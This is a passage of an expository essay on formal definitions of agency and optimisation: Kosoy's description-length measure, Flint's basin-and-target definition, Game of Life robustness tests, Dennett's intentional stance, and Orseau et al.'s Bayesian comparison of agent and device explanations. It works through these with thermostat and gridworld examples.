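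Even a difference of a few bits in description length can change the ranking. Suppose the heater's two seasons are the only environments, and the reward is the fraction of minutes that are comfortable. If the description of winter is 3 bits shorter than that of summer, winter has 8 times the weight. With summer's weight set to 1, "always on" scores 8 and "wait and see" scores 8 × 0.9 + 1, or 8.2. If the difference is 4 bits, the scores are 16 and 15.4, so "always on" is ahead.

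In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter showed that a reference machine can give a very short description to an environment that gives normal rewards as long as the agent follows a particular policy, and no reward ever again after the first departure from it. This environment can dominate the sum. For any policy that a computer can run, there is therefore a reference machine under which it scores as close to the maximum as we like. The choice of machine can also make AIXI repeat one action forever, because its weights lead it to expect that any other action will end all reward permanently. This version of AIXI scores very badly under a more ordinary machine.

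Vanessa Kosoy explains in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) that most quantities based on description length come with theorems that limit how much they depend on the choice of machine. Universal intelligence has no useful theorem of this sort. Hibbard had concluded that the measure is biased unless one restricts which machines are allowed. Someone who sells heaters in Norway can easily justify a restriction because they know which season matters, but it is much harder to justify one when the question is whether something is an agent at all.

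Pareto optimality is another criterion that needs no weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. When the two seasons are the only environments, this criterion rules out the alternating device, because "wait and see" gives more comfortable minutes in both.

But Leike and Hutter proved that in the class of all computable environments, *every* policy is Pareto optimal. The argument is short for policies that don't act at random. If a rival ever behaves differently from a given policy, there is a first point where the two choose different actions after the same history. An environment can supply the readings leading up to that point, then give full reward forever if the agent takes the given policy's action and none otherwise. A finite program can generate this environment, so it belongs to the class, and the rival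 does worse in it. For example, the alternating device turns the heater on in the first minute and "wait and see" doesn't, so an environment that rewards only this first choice is enough to stop "wait and see" from doing at least as well as the alternating device in every environment.

This is the same problem as the tailor-made utility function, except that the tailoring is in the environment. Universal intelligence limits the effect of such environments on the score by giving most of them tiny weights, but those weights depend on the choice of reference machine.

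Kosoy also objects that Legg and Hutter treat reward as something the agent receives along with its observations, so whoever applies the measure has to say which signal is the reward. This may be obvious for a program in training, but not for a tree, which has no input labelled as reward.

### Charging for the goal

Kosoy's repair is to search through all goals and all reference machines, and to subtract the cost of describing whichever pair fits best. One version of her measure, in almost her own notation, is

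g′(π) = sup over U, M of ( log₂ (1 / Pr[E(U | π′) ≥ E(U | π)]) − K(U, M) )

Reading from the left:

- "sup" means the highest value that the bracket can reach or approach.
- U is a utility function that a program can compute. It assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each endless history of observations and actions.
- M is a reference machine, which sets the weights of the environments. E is the expected utility under those weights.
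- π′ is the policy of a randomly chosen program, with shorter programs more likely. "Pr" is the probability that it does at least as well as π.
- K(U, M) is the number of bits needed to describe the goal and the machine together, in some fixed language.

With U and M held fixed, the first term is Yudkowsky's optimisation power, applied to policies instead of outcomes. Yudkowsky had suggested something similar, scoring a plan by how improbably high its expected utility is compared with all possible plans. Kosoy added the second term, which subtracts the number of bits needed to describe the goal and machine. If only one random program in 2⁸⁰ does as well as π on some goal, and the goal and machine take 50 bits to describe, that pair gives 80 − 50 = 30 bits. The score of π is the highest value that any pair gives.

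This prevents a policy from scoring highly on a utility function tailor-made for it. Suppose a policy takes 80 bits to describe. A random program will implement that policy with probability at least about 2⁻⁸⁰, so the first term can't be much above 80. But a utility function that rewards following the policy has to contain a description of it, so it also takes about 80 bits, and the difference between the two terms is roughly zero.

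Kosoy slightly prefers a version called g, in which the first term is the length of the shortest program that does at least as well as π:

g(π) = sup over U, M of ( min K(π′) − K(U, M) )

Here the minimum is over all policies π′ with E(U | π′) ≥ E(U | π). It is an open problem whether the two versions always agree up to a constant. She prefers g because she can show that, for some policies of any desired complexity, nearly the whole description length counts towards the score. For g′ she knows only that the score can be arbitrarily high. She suggests reading g as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. For any policy that a computer can run, g is at most about the policy's description length, while AIXI's score is infinite.

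The machine that weights the environments is now part of the search, so nobody has to choose it. We still have to choose a fixed language for measuring description lengths, but changing this language changes g by at most a constant that is the same for all policies. Universal intelligence lacks a theorem of this kind.

The constant can still be large. The description of "wait and see" is so short that its score must be small, and a difference of a few bits is meaningless when a change of language could reverse it. The same is true of thermostats, stones and bottle caps. Kosoy says there is no canonical way to ascribe a utility function to a rock, and she expects clear answers only for policies with very high scores. I think this limitation is acceptable, since few people need a precise figure for a thermostat.

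In Kosoy's measure, utility depends only on the candidate's own observations and actions. A liver doesn't observe a bank account, so the measure can't directly assign it a goal about one. For the same reason, the measure can't directly assign a doctor a goal about how many people have malaria if she never observes the number. Kosoy treats goals of this kind as a separate unsolved problem.

A commenter on her post pointed out a more serious problem, that some very capable agents may score low. Description length ignores running time. A program that searches the entire tree of chess moves is short and would play perfectly if it ever finished. This short program would do at least as well at winning chess as the best practical program, whose clever shortcuts therefore add almost nothing to its score. The commenter made the argument for approximations to AIXI in general. Kosoy agreed the point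 is important and said it is why she expects this form of the measure to be only a toy model. A realistic measure would have to penalise computation as well as length, and she has sketched such measures.

She also hopes to recover an agent's goal from its policy by looking for the utility functions with the highest or nearly highest score. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have argued that this is essentially impossible from behaviour alone, because of tailor-made utility functions. Kosoy's penalty removes those, but the answer still isn't unique. She conjectured that if a policy is ideal for two utility functions under the same weights, the two must be nearly equivalent, meaning that around any history one is a rescaled version of the other. But the utility can be changed somewhere the policy never goes, for instance by setting it to zero after an action the policy never takes. After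 a commenter asked about this possibility, Kosoy accepted that the conjecture was false as stated, and she has suggested ways to fix it.

Scoring by results can also assign the wrong goal to an agent with false beliefs. A commenter on Filan's Go example imagines Alice, who has spent her life in a room with a button. Everyone has given her excellent evidence that pressing it creates beautiful paintings, and she likes paintings, so she presses it regularly. In fact, the button destroys paintings. Applied naively, Kosoy's criterion would imply that Alice wants to destroy them. To avoid this, the commenter argues, we must either judge all agents by one set of prior beliefs, which makes anyone with different beliefs look silly, or somehow extract Alice's own beliefs from her. The 2023 formula searches over prior beliefs, represented by M, so it could attribute to Alice a love of paintings and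 a false belief about the button. But it would do so only if that pair scored better than the alternatives, and the best-scoring pair is not guaranteed to be the one Alice actually has.

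## Robust optimisation as return to a target after disturbance

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint proposes a definition of optimisation based on disturbing a system while it runs and checking whether it still ends up in the same place. For example, if someone knocks down part of a half-built house overnight, the builders rebuild it the next day and still finish the house. This definition doesn't require comparing a result with a default or a policy with its rivals.

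Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to evolve from any configuration in a large set, the basin of attraction, towards a small set of target configurations, and keeps doing so despite disturbances. The system includes everything involved. When people build a house, that means the builders, the bricks, the food and the power supply, so there is no separate optimiser outside the system.

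This is close to the mathematics of dynamical systems, which describes anything whose next state depends on its current one. In that language the definition has five ingredients:

- X, the configuration space, is the set of all arrangements the system could be in.
- F is the rule that takes each configuration to the next one.
- B, the basin, is a set of starting configurations in X.
- T, the target, is a small part of B.
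- D is the set of permitted disturbances, each of which moves the system from one configuration to another.

The system is an optimising system if every path that starts in B enters T and stays there, even when a disturbance from D interrupts it. "Enters and stays" is one reading of Flint's "evolve towards". A commenter on the essay noticed that Flint doesn't specify whether the system has to arrive or only get closer. Defining "closer" would require a measure of distance.

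Mathematicians call this kind of target an attractor. It can be a single point, like the bottom of a bowl, or a limit cycle, a loop that nearby paths wind towards and then follow forever.

### Overwriting the answer

Flint's first example is a short program that computes the square root of two. It starts with a guess of x = 1 and adjusts x to make (x² − 2)² as small as possible. At each step it calculates the slope, 4x(x² − 2), multiplies it by 0.001 and subtracts the result from the guess. At x = 1 the slope is −4, so the next guess is 1.004. The program stops when the slope is very close to zero.

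Now suppose someone overwrites the guess with 3 while the program is running. The slope there is 84, so the next guess is 2.916, and the guesses keep falling until they reach √2, the same answer the program would have given without the interruption. Most programs would instead crash or give a wrong answer if someone changed an important variable halfway through.

The program is less robust than Flint suggests, though. He describes the basin as every number the computer can store and the target as √2 alone. But a starting guess of −1 leads to −√2, and a guess of 0 stops the program at once because the slope there is zero. A guess of 20 jumps to −11.84 and also ends at −√2. If the guess is above about 22.4 or below about −22.4, each step overshoots by more than the last and the guesses grow without limit. The example works with a smaller basin, such as the numbers between 1 and 10, but it shows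 that a basin is easy to get wrong even for a few lines of code.

### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Flint compares optimising systems on three scales. *Robustness* is how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb, and how large they can be, without changing where it ends up. *Duality* is how far the system can be divided into a part that optimises and a part that it acts on. *Retargetability* is whether a microscopic change could give the system a different target while leaving it an optimising system.

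A ball in a valley scores low on all three. Its basin is the whole valley and its target is the bottom. It rolls back after a push, but a barrier would stop it, and a cube in its place would not roll at all. No part of the system does the optimising, and changing the target would require reshaping the valley.

Flint then adds a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom. The robot can lift the ball over a barrier, so the system is more robust, and it now divides fairly cleanly into robot and ball. It also has new weaknesses, since cutting a wire could disable the robot, and changing the sign of one calculation could make the robot carry the ball to the highest point instead. The system is retargetable because this second kind of change is possible. Flint suggests that such changes may point to something like the concept of an agent, because they let people give the system a goal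 of their own.

One commenter noticed that it is easier to retarget a system through its sensors than through its actions. If someone makes a thermostat's thermometer read 3 degrees too low, the thermostat will hold the room 3 degrees warmer than before. Getting the same result by tampering with the heater is much harder.

Duality is a less reliable sign of an agent. Another commenter pointed out that a well-built AI should keep working after losing a server or some of its data, so it won't stand out as the fragile part of the system. Flint agreed that duality is a poor guide to whether a system contains an AI.

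His main example of low duality is a tree growing in a sealed box of soil and air 100 metres on each side. The basin is every configuration with a viable tree in it, including a seed in the ground. The target is every configuration in which the tree has reached its full size, and these are a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange the same atoms. The tree grows back if someone cuts off a branch or even cuts through the trunk at its base. But no part of the tree does the optimising, not even the DNA, because every cell has a copy and a copy does nothing without the cell's machinery.

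Flint concludes that a tree is an optimising system but not a goal-directed agent. A commenter doubted that a tree isn't an agent, because it grows towards light and drops its leaves with the seasons, which looks a little like modelling its surroundings and making decisions. Nobody can identify which part of the tree would do this, but that doesn't rule it out.

### Cases the definition should exclude

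Flint's definition excludes Filan's bottle cap for two reasons. The water starts and ends inside the bottle, so the target is no smaller than the basin. And if someone moves a water molecule outside, it has no tendency to go back.

The first reason depends on how Flint chose the basin. A reader of the essay asked what happens if the basin also includes molecules elsewhere in a sealed room. With an ordinary cap, these molecules stay out of the bottle and the system fails the test. With a cap that lets water in but not out, every molecule eventually ends up in the bottle and the system passes. So it seems better to choose a basin larger than the target and then see how the system behaves.

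But this still excludes some systems that most people would want to include. A commenter imagined a highly capable AI whose only goal is to keep a chess set in a certain position for as long as possible, and which has no further goal once anyone disturbs the pieces. Its target is as large as its basin, and it doesn't recover after a disturbance, so Flint's criteria exclude it, just as they exclude the bottle cap.

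Flint accepts that a person earning money, together with the rest of the economy, is an optimising system whose target is a high bank balance. But he thinks asking whether the person's liver is the part that does the optimising is a mistake, much like asking whether the fuel pump is the part of a car that does the moving. That is a reasonable answer for the liver, but it doesn't help the programmer in Filan's original problem, who wants to know whether a particular neural network is an optimiser.

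Flint uses billiard balls moving around a table as an example of a system that isn't optimising. Moving one ball changes where they all come to rest, so they don't return to any particular arrangement. This conclusion depends on requiring the target to specify the balls' positions. If the target is instead "all the balls are at rest", friction brings the table there from almost any start and after almost any push.

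Flint gives opposite verdicts on a satellite in orbit. He first says that it isn't an optimising system, because after a push it follows a new orbit instead of returning to the old one. Later, he uses the same example to illustrate a limit cycle, which he counts as a kind of target. The first verdict is correct if gravity is the only force on the satellite. Its orbit is a loop, but nearby paths don't converge to it, so it isn't an attractor.

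A satellite can be an optimising system for one orbit, for a crash, or for no target at all, depending on which forces we include and which target we choose. The thin air at low altitudes slows it, so from a wide range of orbits it ends up as wreckage on the ground. If it has thrusters that correct its course, it returns to its chosen orbit instead. The definition therefore classifies a system *under a description*, and Flint doesn't give a rule for choosing the description.

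### How small is the target?

For example, suppose a room's temperature can be anything from 0 to 40 degrees, and a thermostat that can both heat and cool the room halves the gap to 20 degrees at each step. The target range is 19.5 to 20.5 degrees.

From 0 degrees, the gap shrinks from 20 to 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25, 0.625 and 0.3125, so the room reaches the target in six steps. No starting temperature takes longer, so the basin is the whole space. If someone then opens a window and the temperature falls to 12, the room returns to the target in four more steps. The system therefore passes Flint's test.

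The target covers 1 degree out of 40, or 2.5% of the basin. But this weights every degree equally. We could instead weight temperatures by how often they occur in rooms. If half the weight is spread evenly between 19 and 21 degrees and the other half covers everything else, the target is 25% of the basin. Or we could describe the room only as cold, comfortable or hot and count these equally, which makes the target, "comfortable", a third of the basin.

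| How we measure the space | Target's share of the basin | The same in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Every degree counts equally | 2.5% | 5.3 |
| Half the weight between 19 and 21 degrees | 25% | 2 |
| Three equal states | 33% | 1.6 |

The last column converts the share to bits in the same way as Yudkowsky's optimisation power. The thermostat behaves the same way in all three rows. So although Flint doesn't compare the result with a default, he still needs a reference measure to decide whether a target is small.

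We can also make the target as small as we like by adding irrelevant details to the description. A commenter suggested adding variables that the system always resets to zero. If we attach a 1,024-position counter that returns to zero at every step to the thermostat, the target's share under the first measure falls from 2.5% to about 0.0024%. That adds 10 bits, though the thermostat controls the temperature no better than before. The commenter thought that preferring simple descriptions might help, but that the result would probably still depend on the observer's prior assumptions.

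### Is the part about disturbances redundant?

A review of the essay argues that the words "despite perturbations" add nothing to the definition. The definition already requires every path that starts in the basin to reach the target, so it covers any disturbance that moves the system to another configuration in the basin. If a disturbance moves the system out of the basin, the definition does not require the system to reach the target.

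This is correct for a single push, or for a few pushes with enough time between them, but not for disturbances that keep happening. Suppose a draught cools the room by 1 degree at every step, after the thermostat has halved the gap. Wherever the temperature starts, it settles at 18 degrees, which is outside the target. With a draught of 0.2 degrees per step, it settles at 19.6, which is inside. The basin is the same in both cases, so the basin alone doesn't determine which draughts the thermostat can withstand.

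A permanent draught is arguably part of the rule F rather than a disturbance, and Flint might have to accept this because he wants to study closed systems. The useful question about robustness is then how much the rule can change before the system misses its target, and the clause about disturbances needs to specify which changes count.

### Entropy, death and targets that are too large

The second law of thermodynamics creates a harder problem. A closed system tends towards maximum entropy, a state in which its matter and energy are spread out as evenly as possible. It does so from almost any starting state and despite almost any disturbance. Flint considers whether the whole universe is therefore an optimising system with maximum entropy as its target. He answers that it isn't, or is only an extremely weak one, because nearly all possible configurations are already close to maximum entropy,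 which makes the target almost as large as the basin.

The same reasoning should exclude death. An animal eventually dies from any starting condition, but vastly more arrangements of its atoms are dead than alive. But if we use a coarser description with just two states, "alive" and "dead", death is half of the space and looks like a plausible target.

Counting exact configurations also excludes the cases Flint wants to keep. A commenter gave the example of a mushroom growing from spores in a sealed box of soil and air. The growth releases heat, and once we count all the ways that heat can be distributed, there are more configurations with a grown mushroom than without one. In any closed system, the basic laws of physics never merge two exact configurations into one, so a large set of starting configurations can't move into a smaller set and stay there. A house under construction or a thermostat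 seems to do this only because we ignore where the heat goes.

Flint suggests two amendments for systems that eventually run down. We can assume that an outside power source keeps the system going, or ask only whether the system tends towards the target up to some fixed time. The time limit allows for the eventual decay of every house, but it doesn't solve the counting problem. To solve that, we have to let heat leave the system or describe the system coarsely enough to leave the heat out. Both are sensible in practice, but they mean giving up the exact, closed system Flint started with.

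Some natural processes pass the test even under a sensible description. Commenters asked about a black hole that sits in the middle of a galaxy and pulls in matter from a wide range of starting positions. Flint accepted that this is an optimising system. He compared it to a ball rolling down a hill and said that his definition is therefore not yet a good definition of agency.

### Optimisers without a path or a destination

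Some optimisers do not follow a path along which they could be disturbed. For example, the square-root problem can also be solved with algebra. A program can calculate the slope, 4x(x² − 2), find where it is zero, compare the three solutions (0, √2 and −√2) and return the positive one of the two that give the smallest value. It never has an estimate that it gradually improves, and if someone overwrites an intermediate result, the answer will probably be wrong.

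One commenter considered this the biggest objection to the definition, because "make this quantity as large as possible" contains no reference to time. Another replied that the computer still passes through a series of physical states, so we can use its initial state as the starting point. We can, but the program still doesn't recover from disturbances, so anyone who wants to include it has to drop the requirement Flint considers most important. The other option is to say that he was defining physical optimisation, and that a program can solve an optimisation problem without being an optimising system. That fits his essay better, although it leaves out a machine that makes one perfect plan and then carries it out blindly.

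Other optimisers have no target set. Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible will try to go faster whatever speed they have reached. Several commenters proposed replacing the target with a utility function and requiring the system to keep raising it despite disturbances. Flint was wary of this because, as with tailor-made utility functions, one can invent an ordering to fit any system. He thought restricting the definition to orderings with a short description might be acceptable but seemed "quite dicey". The target set is cruder than a utility function, but someone can look at it and judge whether it is small.

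### Tests in the Game of Life

Arguments about trees and galaxies are hard to settle because nobody can write down all their configurations. Krakovna and Kumar (2021), in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, moved the question to a much simpler world. The Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway in 1970, is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At each step, a living cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Nobody makes any moves after setting the first arrangement, yet the grid can simulate any Turing machine, according to Wikipedia's *Conway's Game of Life*.

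Krakovna and Kumar call an arrangement of cells a pattern. To ask how a pattern p would behave in different surroundings, they place it in a context c, which is the rest of the board, and write the combined board as c(p). A property P is a set of boards, and plays the part of the target. Their definition is:

p is robust for P within a set of contexts C if, for every c in C, the board that starts as c(p) eventually reaches a board in P.

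A good example is the "eater", a small pattern that can absorb a glider, a five-cell pattern that travels diagonally across the board. If C contains boards with a suitable glider heading for the eater, and P contains only the board with the eater alone, then the eater is robust for P within C. Krakovna and Kumar compare the eater to the ball in the valley, and a glider to the satellite, because a collision can redirect a glider and it won't return to its old course.

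They compare the bottle cap to a "block", four living cells in a square, which stays as it is when nothing touches it. They don't count the block as an optimising system, because it is easy to disturb. But it has a very small basin, because it recovers from one kind of damage. If someone kills one of its four cells, the empty corner has exactly three living neighbours, so the cell comes back at the next step. If someone instead adds a living cell that touches a corner diagonally, the block turns into a different, five-cell pattern and stays that way.

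Krakovna and Kumar also corrected one of their own examples. They had originally counted the empty board as an optimising system, since a stray living cell with no neighbours dies at the next step and leaves the board empty again. They then realised that every finite pattern is an optimising system by this criterion, which they admit is "not very interesting". If a stray cell is far enough from any stable pattern, the board soon returns to that pattern alone. A commenter suggested separating parts of the board that can't affect each other in the time available, so that a pattern doesn't count as optimising because of what happens to a distant cell.

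To judge retargetability, Krakovna and Kumar ask whether a small change to a pattern would make it robust for a different property within the same contexts. Rotating a glider gun, which fires a stream of gliders, can send them into any quarter of the board. Rotation is a small change when measured by the length of its description, but a large one when measured by the number of cells that differ. A pattern that simulates a Turing machine is also retargetable, because a different input leads to a different output. This also makes it fragile, since anything on the board that alters the input will change its target. Krakovna and Kumar therefore suspect that it may be difficult for a pattern to be both robust and retargetable, but they leave the question open.

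Configurations are clearly defined in the Game of Life, but it's still unclear how to measure the size of a set of them. A pattern seems more like an optimising system when C is larger and P is smaller, and Krakovna and Kumar say they haven't found a clearly correct notion of size. Their candidates for the size of P include the number of boards in it, the number of living cells on those boards, and its description length. A commenter suggested the logarithm of the number of boards, by analogy with entropy in physics. On an infinite grid, one would first have to decide how much of the board to count.

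In a later online discussion of Flint's work, one participant proposed measuring optimisation by ranking the states, scoring every possible path by how far it moves up the ranking, and comparing the system's own path with the average. Suppose the thermostat starts at 12 degrees and we score paths by how much closer they bring the room to 20. After four steps the gap has fallen from 8 degrees to 0.5, a gain of 7.5. If all final temperatures from 0 to 40 are equally likely, the average final gap is 10, so the average path widens the gap by 2. The thermostat therefore beats the average by 9.5 degrees. But treating those temperatures as equally likely is again a choice of measure. Another participant objected that Flint's idea is to look for basins in the dynamics of the whole system, without comparing anything to an average. That seems right, and the proposal is closer to Yudkowsky's score than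 to Flint's test.

### Three kinds of robustness

"Robustly optimises" can mean that a system succeeds after someone disturbs its state, that it succeeds in many different environments, or that it succeeds after someone changes how its actions produce results. A system can pass any one of these tests and fail another.

A heater that is always on and has no thermometer could make the room approach a temperature 15 degrees above the air outside, closing half the gap at each step. When it is 5 degrees outside, the room approaches 20 degrees from any starting point and recovers whenever someone opens a window for a minute. This is exactly the same rule as the thermostat's, so Flint's test doesn't distinguish the two devices at that outdoor temperature. When it is 15 degrees outside, the thermostat still brings the room to 20 but the heater brings it to 30, so the heater is robust to disturbed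 states but not to varied environments.

By contrast, the program that solves for the square root by algebra can be extended to find the lowest point of many other functions, but it may fail if someone overwrites one number halfway through the calculation.

The thermostat fails if someone swaps its connections so that the signal for heating cools the room and the signal for cooling heats it. The gap to 20 degrees then grows by half at each step, from 1 degree to 1.5 and then 2.25. A better controller could send the heating signal for one step when it starts up, check whether the room gets warmer, and store the result. It would cope with swapped connections, but unlike an ordinary thermostat, it would have a memory that someone could corrupt. If someone later flipped the stored result, the controller would drive the room away from 20 degrees.

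| Device | Room's temperature disturbed | Different weather | Connections swapped before it starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater that is always on | Recovers | Fails | Fails |
| Thermostat | Recovers | Succeeds | Fails |
| Controller that tests its connections | Recovers | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The review of Flint's essay treats the second kind of robustness as essential to agency. It defines an agent as something that can steer a whole class of possible worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in, or, in short, as optimisation plus learning. The reviewer argues that ignoring learning puts pandemics and runaway global warming in the same category as dangerous AI, even though they need very different solutions. The always-on heater supports this point, because it does well on a 5-degree day without being able to detect the temperature.

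Flint could reply that the weather and the wiring are also parts of the physical system, so changing them also disturbs its configuration. The three tests then become one test with a larger configuration space. In that space, the heater's basin includes only days when the outside air is between about 4.5 and 5.5 degrees, while the thermostat's includes any weather that its equipment is powerful enough to counter. This ranks the two correctly, but only after someone has decided to include the weather in the system.

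## Agency as the explanation that predicts behaviour best

When someone throws a brick at a man, it is easy to predict that he will duck. He sees the brick, believes it will hit him and doesn't want it to. To predict the same movement from physics, we would have to follow the light from the brick to his eyes and the signals from his eyes to his muscles, which nobody can do in practice. The example comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*. He calls the easy method the intentional stance, and contrasts it with two others:

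- The *physical stance* predicts what a thing will do from the laws of physics and what the thing is made of.
- The *design stance* assumes that the thing works as its designer intended. Someone who expects an alarm clock to ring at seven is using it.
- The *intentional stance* treats the thing as a rational agent. It assigns the thing some beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those desires if those beliefs are true.

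Since *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett has called a thing that suits the third method an intentional system. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) explains that any object qualifies if we can usefully predict its behaviour by assuming that it will behave rationally. "Usefully" is meant to keep the definition from applying to everything. A tailor-made utility function predicts nothing, because we have to know the behaviour before we can write the function.

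### Patterns that are really there

If goals are only a tool for prediction, they may seem to be a convenient fiction. Dennett compares them to centres of gravity, which are abstract points that physicists have good reason to use. He contrasts these with his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he has ever lost, which is just as well defined but useless.

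Dennett counts a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list, even if nobody has found that description. Suppose there are ten rows of ninety dots, alternating between ten black dots and ten white ones. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, while stating the rule takes far fewer. If some dots have the wrong colour, we can list them as exceptions at about 10 bits each. The rule saves less as the exceptions multiply, and eventually it saves nothing.

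He then applies this to the Game of Life. Because the grid can simulate any computer, an arrangement of perhaps 10¹³ cells could play chess against itself. Someone who applied the game's rule to every cell would predict each future board perfectly, but to learn White's next move, they would have to follow trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. Someone who recognised the chess program could work out a good move for White in their head and predict that White will play it. They would sometimes be wrong, because the program might play badly or stray debris might break the machine.

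We can understand this grid completely, because nothing in it is hidden and its physics can be stated in one sentence. Treating part of it as a chess player still saves us a vast amount of work. The example is therefore a good reply to the suggestion that "optimiser" is only a label for things we don't understand.

### The stone, the thermostat and the Go program

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, use three of Dennett's examples to show how the comparison works.

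Newton's laws predict the parabola that a thrown stone follows. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground adds nothing to this prediction, and doesn't explain why the stone takes that path and not another.

A thermostat is a borderline case because the rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple and predict the same behaviour.

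The third example is the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. The network can play well even without searching through future moves. A mechanical description would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. This is a strong reason to take the intentional stance towards the network, although it only reacts to the current position. By the same reasoning, a look-up table that played equally well would also count as an agent.

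Some of Dennett's allies would like to exclude the thermostat from the things that have beliefs and desires. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a "unity condition", which allows talk of beliefs and desires only when it connects episodes of behaviour that otherwise have nothing in common. A hungry dog might dig, beg or open a cupboard, and "it wants food" connects all three. A thermostat's episodes already share a mechanical description, so attributing a desire to it connects nothing more. This condition is sensible, but applying it still requires judging which episodes are "otherwise" unconnected.

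### Agents against devices

Orseau and colleagues turned the comparison into a calculation. They consider a system that receives an input and returns an output at each step, and two kinds of explanation for its outputs.

1. A *device* is a rule that gives a probability for each possible output, based on the history so far. Every device gets a weight, and the weights add up to one. D is the weighted average of the probabilities that the devices give to the outputs the system actually produced.
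2. An *agent* is a utility function together with a planner that works out the best action for it. The agent chooses a best action with probability 1 − ε, and makes an error with probability ε. A is the average probability of the same outputs over all error rates and all utility functions, again with weights.
3. Before anyone sees the outputs, "agent" and "device" each have a probability of one half.
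4. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system is an agent is then A / (A + D).

The researchers tried this in a small grid world, where a triangle moves up, down, left or right among walls and four coloured balloons. A device's move depends only on the kind of cell in front of it and its own last move. Six kinds of cell and four last moves give 24 situations, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, tables that assign one move to each situation. The device explanation also allows for errors, and in effect it estimates the table from the triangle's past moves. The first time a situation arises, every move has a probability of 1/4. If the triangle makes the same move each time that situation arises, the probability of that move rises to 2/5, then 1/2, then 4/7.

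The agent side has four equally weighted goals, one for each balloon. Suppose the triangle makes 20 moves, each the only best move towards the red balloon. An agent with that goal would take this path with probability 1/21, averaged over all error rates. Since the goal has a weight of 1/4, A is at least 1/84. Guessing each move at random would give the path a probability of 1 in 4²⁰, or about one in a trillion.

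The results are negative log likelihoods, the negative natural logarithms of D and A. The explanation with the lower value predicted the path better, and a difference of 1 means it made the path about 2.7 times as probable as the other did.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 |
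| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Moving at random | 141.64 | 144.11 |

For the straight path, the scores differ by 6.85. The path is therefore e^6.85, or about 944, times as probable under the agent explanation. With equal prior odds, the probability that the triangle is an agent is 944/945, or 99.9%.

Circling gives the opposite result. The same few situations keep coming up and the triangle responds in the same way each time, so the device explanation soon predicts it well. The agent explanation scores 37.48, which is worse than the 34.7 from guessing each of the 25 moves with a fair four-sided die.

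The triangle that took 66 steps still counts as an agent, even though it wasted 30 of them. The balloon was hard to reach, and a system that only reacted to nearby cells would have been even less likely to get there.

### Random moves and changes of mind

When the triangle chose 100 moves at random, the test gave a 92% probability that it was a device. The scores differ by only 2.47, but that difference makes the path about 12 times as probable under the device explanation, and odds of 12 to 1 correspond to a probability of 92%.

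Neither explanation predicts well in this case, since the four-sided die would have scored about 138.6, better than both. Each explanation can imitate a die, the device by having no preferred move and the agent by constantly making errors, but each also assigns probability to many other possibilities. If pure chance were a third option with the same prior odds, it would end up with a probability of about 95%. With only two options, the probabilities must add up to one, so a small difference between two bad explanations looks like strong support for one of them.

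Some of that difference was luck. In one situation, where the triangle had just moved up and faced a wall, it happened to go right all four times. The device explanation gave this run a probability of 1/35, compared with 1/256 for a die. This run accounted for about 2 points of the 2.47-point lead.

In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon, turned away before reaching it and went to a different one. An agent with one fixed goal must have made a long series of errors to produce this path, so the agent explanation scored 92.14 and the device explanation 64.49, where lower is better. Orseau and colleagues then used a prior that lets the agent change its goal at step t with probability 1/(t + 1), so changes become rarer over time. The agent explanation's score fell to 30.30. For the same path, the odds went from about a trillion to one in favour of a device to about 700 trillion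 to one in favour of an agent.

The new prior is reasonable, because people change their minds. But the reversal means a verdict of "device" is only as reliable as the model of an agent used to reach it. A system with an unfamiliar kind of goal, or an unfamiliar way of pursuing one, could look like a device until somebody thought of the right model.

### What the observer has to supply

The results depend heavily on the four hand-picked goals. "It wants to avoid walls" naturally describes a triangle that turns at every wall, but it wasn't on the list. Suppose we add a fifth goal, "keep running in this circle", which makes exactly one move best at each step. The agent explanation then gives the circling path a probability of at least 1/26 × 1/5, or 1/130, for a score of no more than 4.9. The device explanation still scores 18.01, so the circling triangle now counts as an agent, at odds of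 about 500,000 to 1.

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove a version of the triviality result in which we can choose both the goal and the beliefs about the environment. For every deterministic policy, some combination of goal and beliefs makes that policy the only optimal one. For example, we can say that the system believes it will lose all chance of success if it ever acts differently. They present this as a challenge to tests like that of Orseau and colleagues, since being optimal for some goal doesn't distinguish one system's behaviour from another's.

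Their result is a more serious problem for definitions that don't compare explanations. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes checking whether a system's internal dynamics are consistent with its having beliefs and acting optimally on them, instead of checking which stance predicts better. This gives an exact definition of a rational agent. But McGregor and colleagues expect that some consistent interpretations will rarely, if ever, help to explain a real system, and their own framework doesn't yet provide a way to judge which interpretations are better.

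The usual response is to prefer simple explanations. In the general version of their test, Orseau and colleagues weight devices by description length, halving the weight for each extra bit, and suggest weighting goals similarly. As with Kosoy's penalty, the goal of running in a particular circle is then penalised because its description must include the circle. In the example above, the fifth goal loses its advantage if its weight is about 19 bits smaller. The description of "reach the red balloon" stays the same length however long and winding the route is, so that goal keeps its advantage.

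Simplicity doesn't always settle whether a system is an agent, because which description is shorter can depend on the language. Suppose that, in one language, the thermostat's rule is 3 bits shorter than its goal. The odds are then 8 to 1 that it is a device rather than an agent, but in another language the goal might be shorter. Watching the thermostat for longer doesn't change the odds in either language, because both descriptions predict the same behaviour and evidence helps only when explanations make different predictions.

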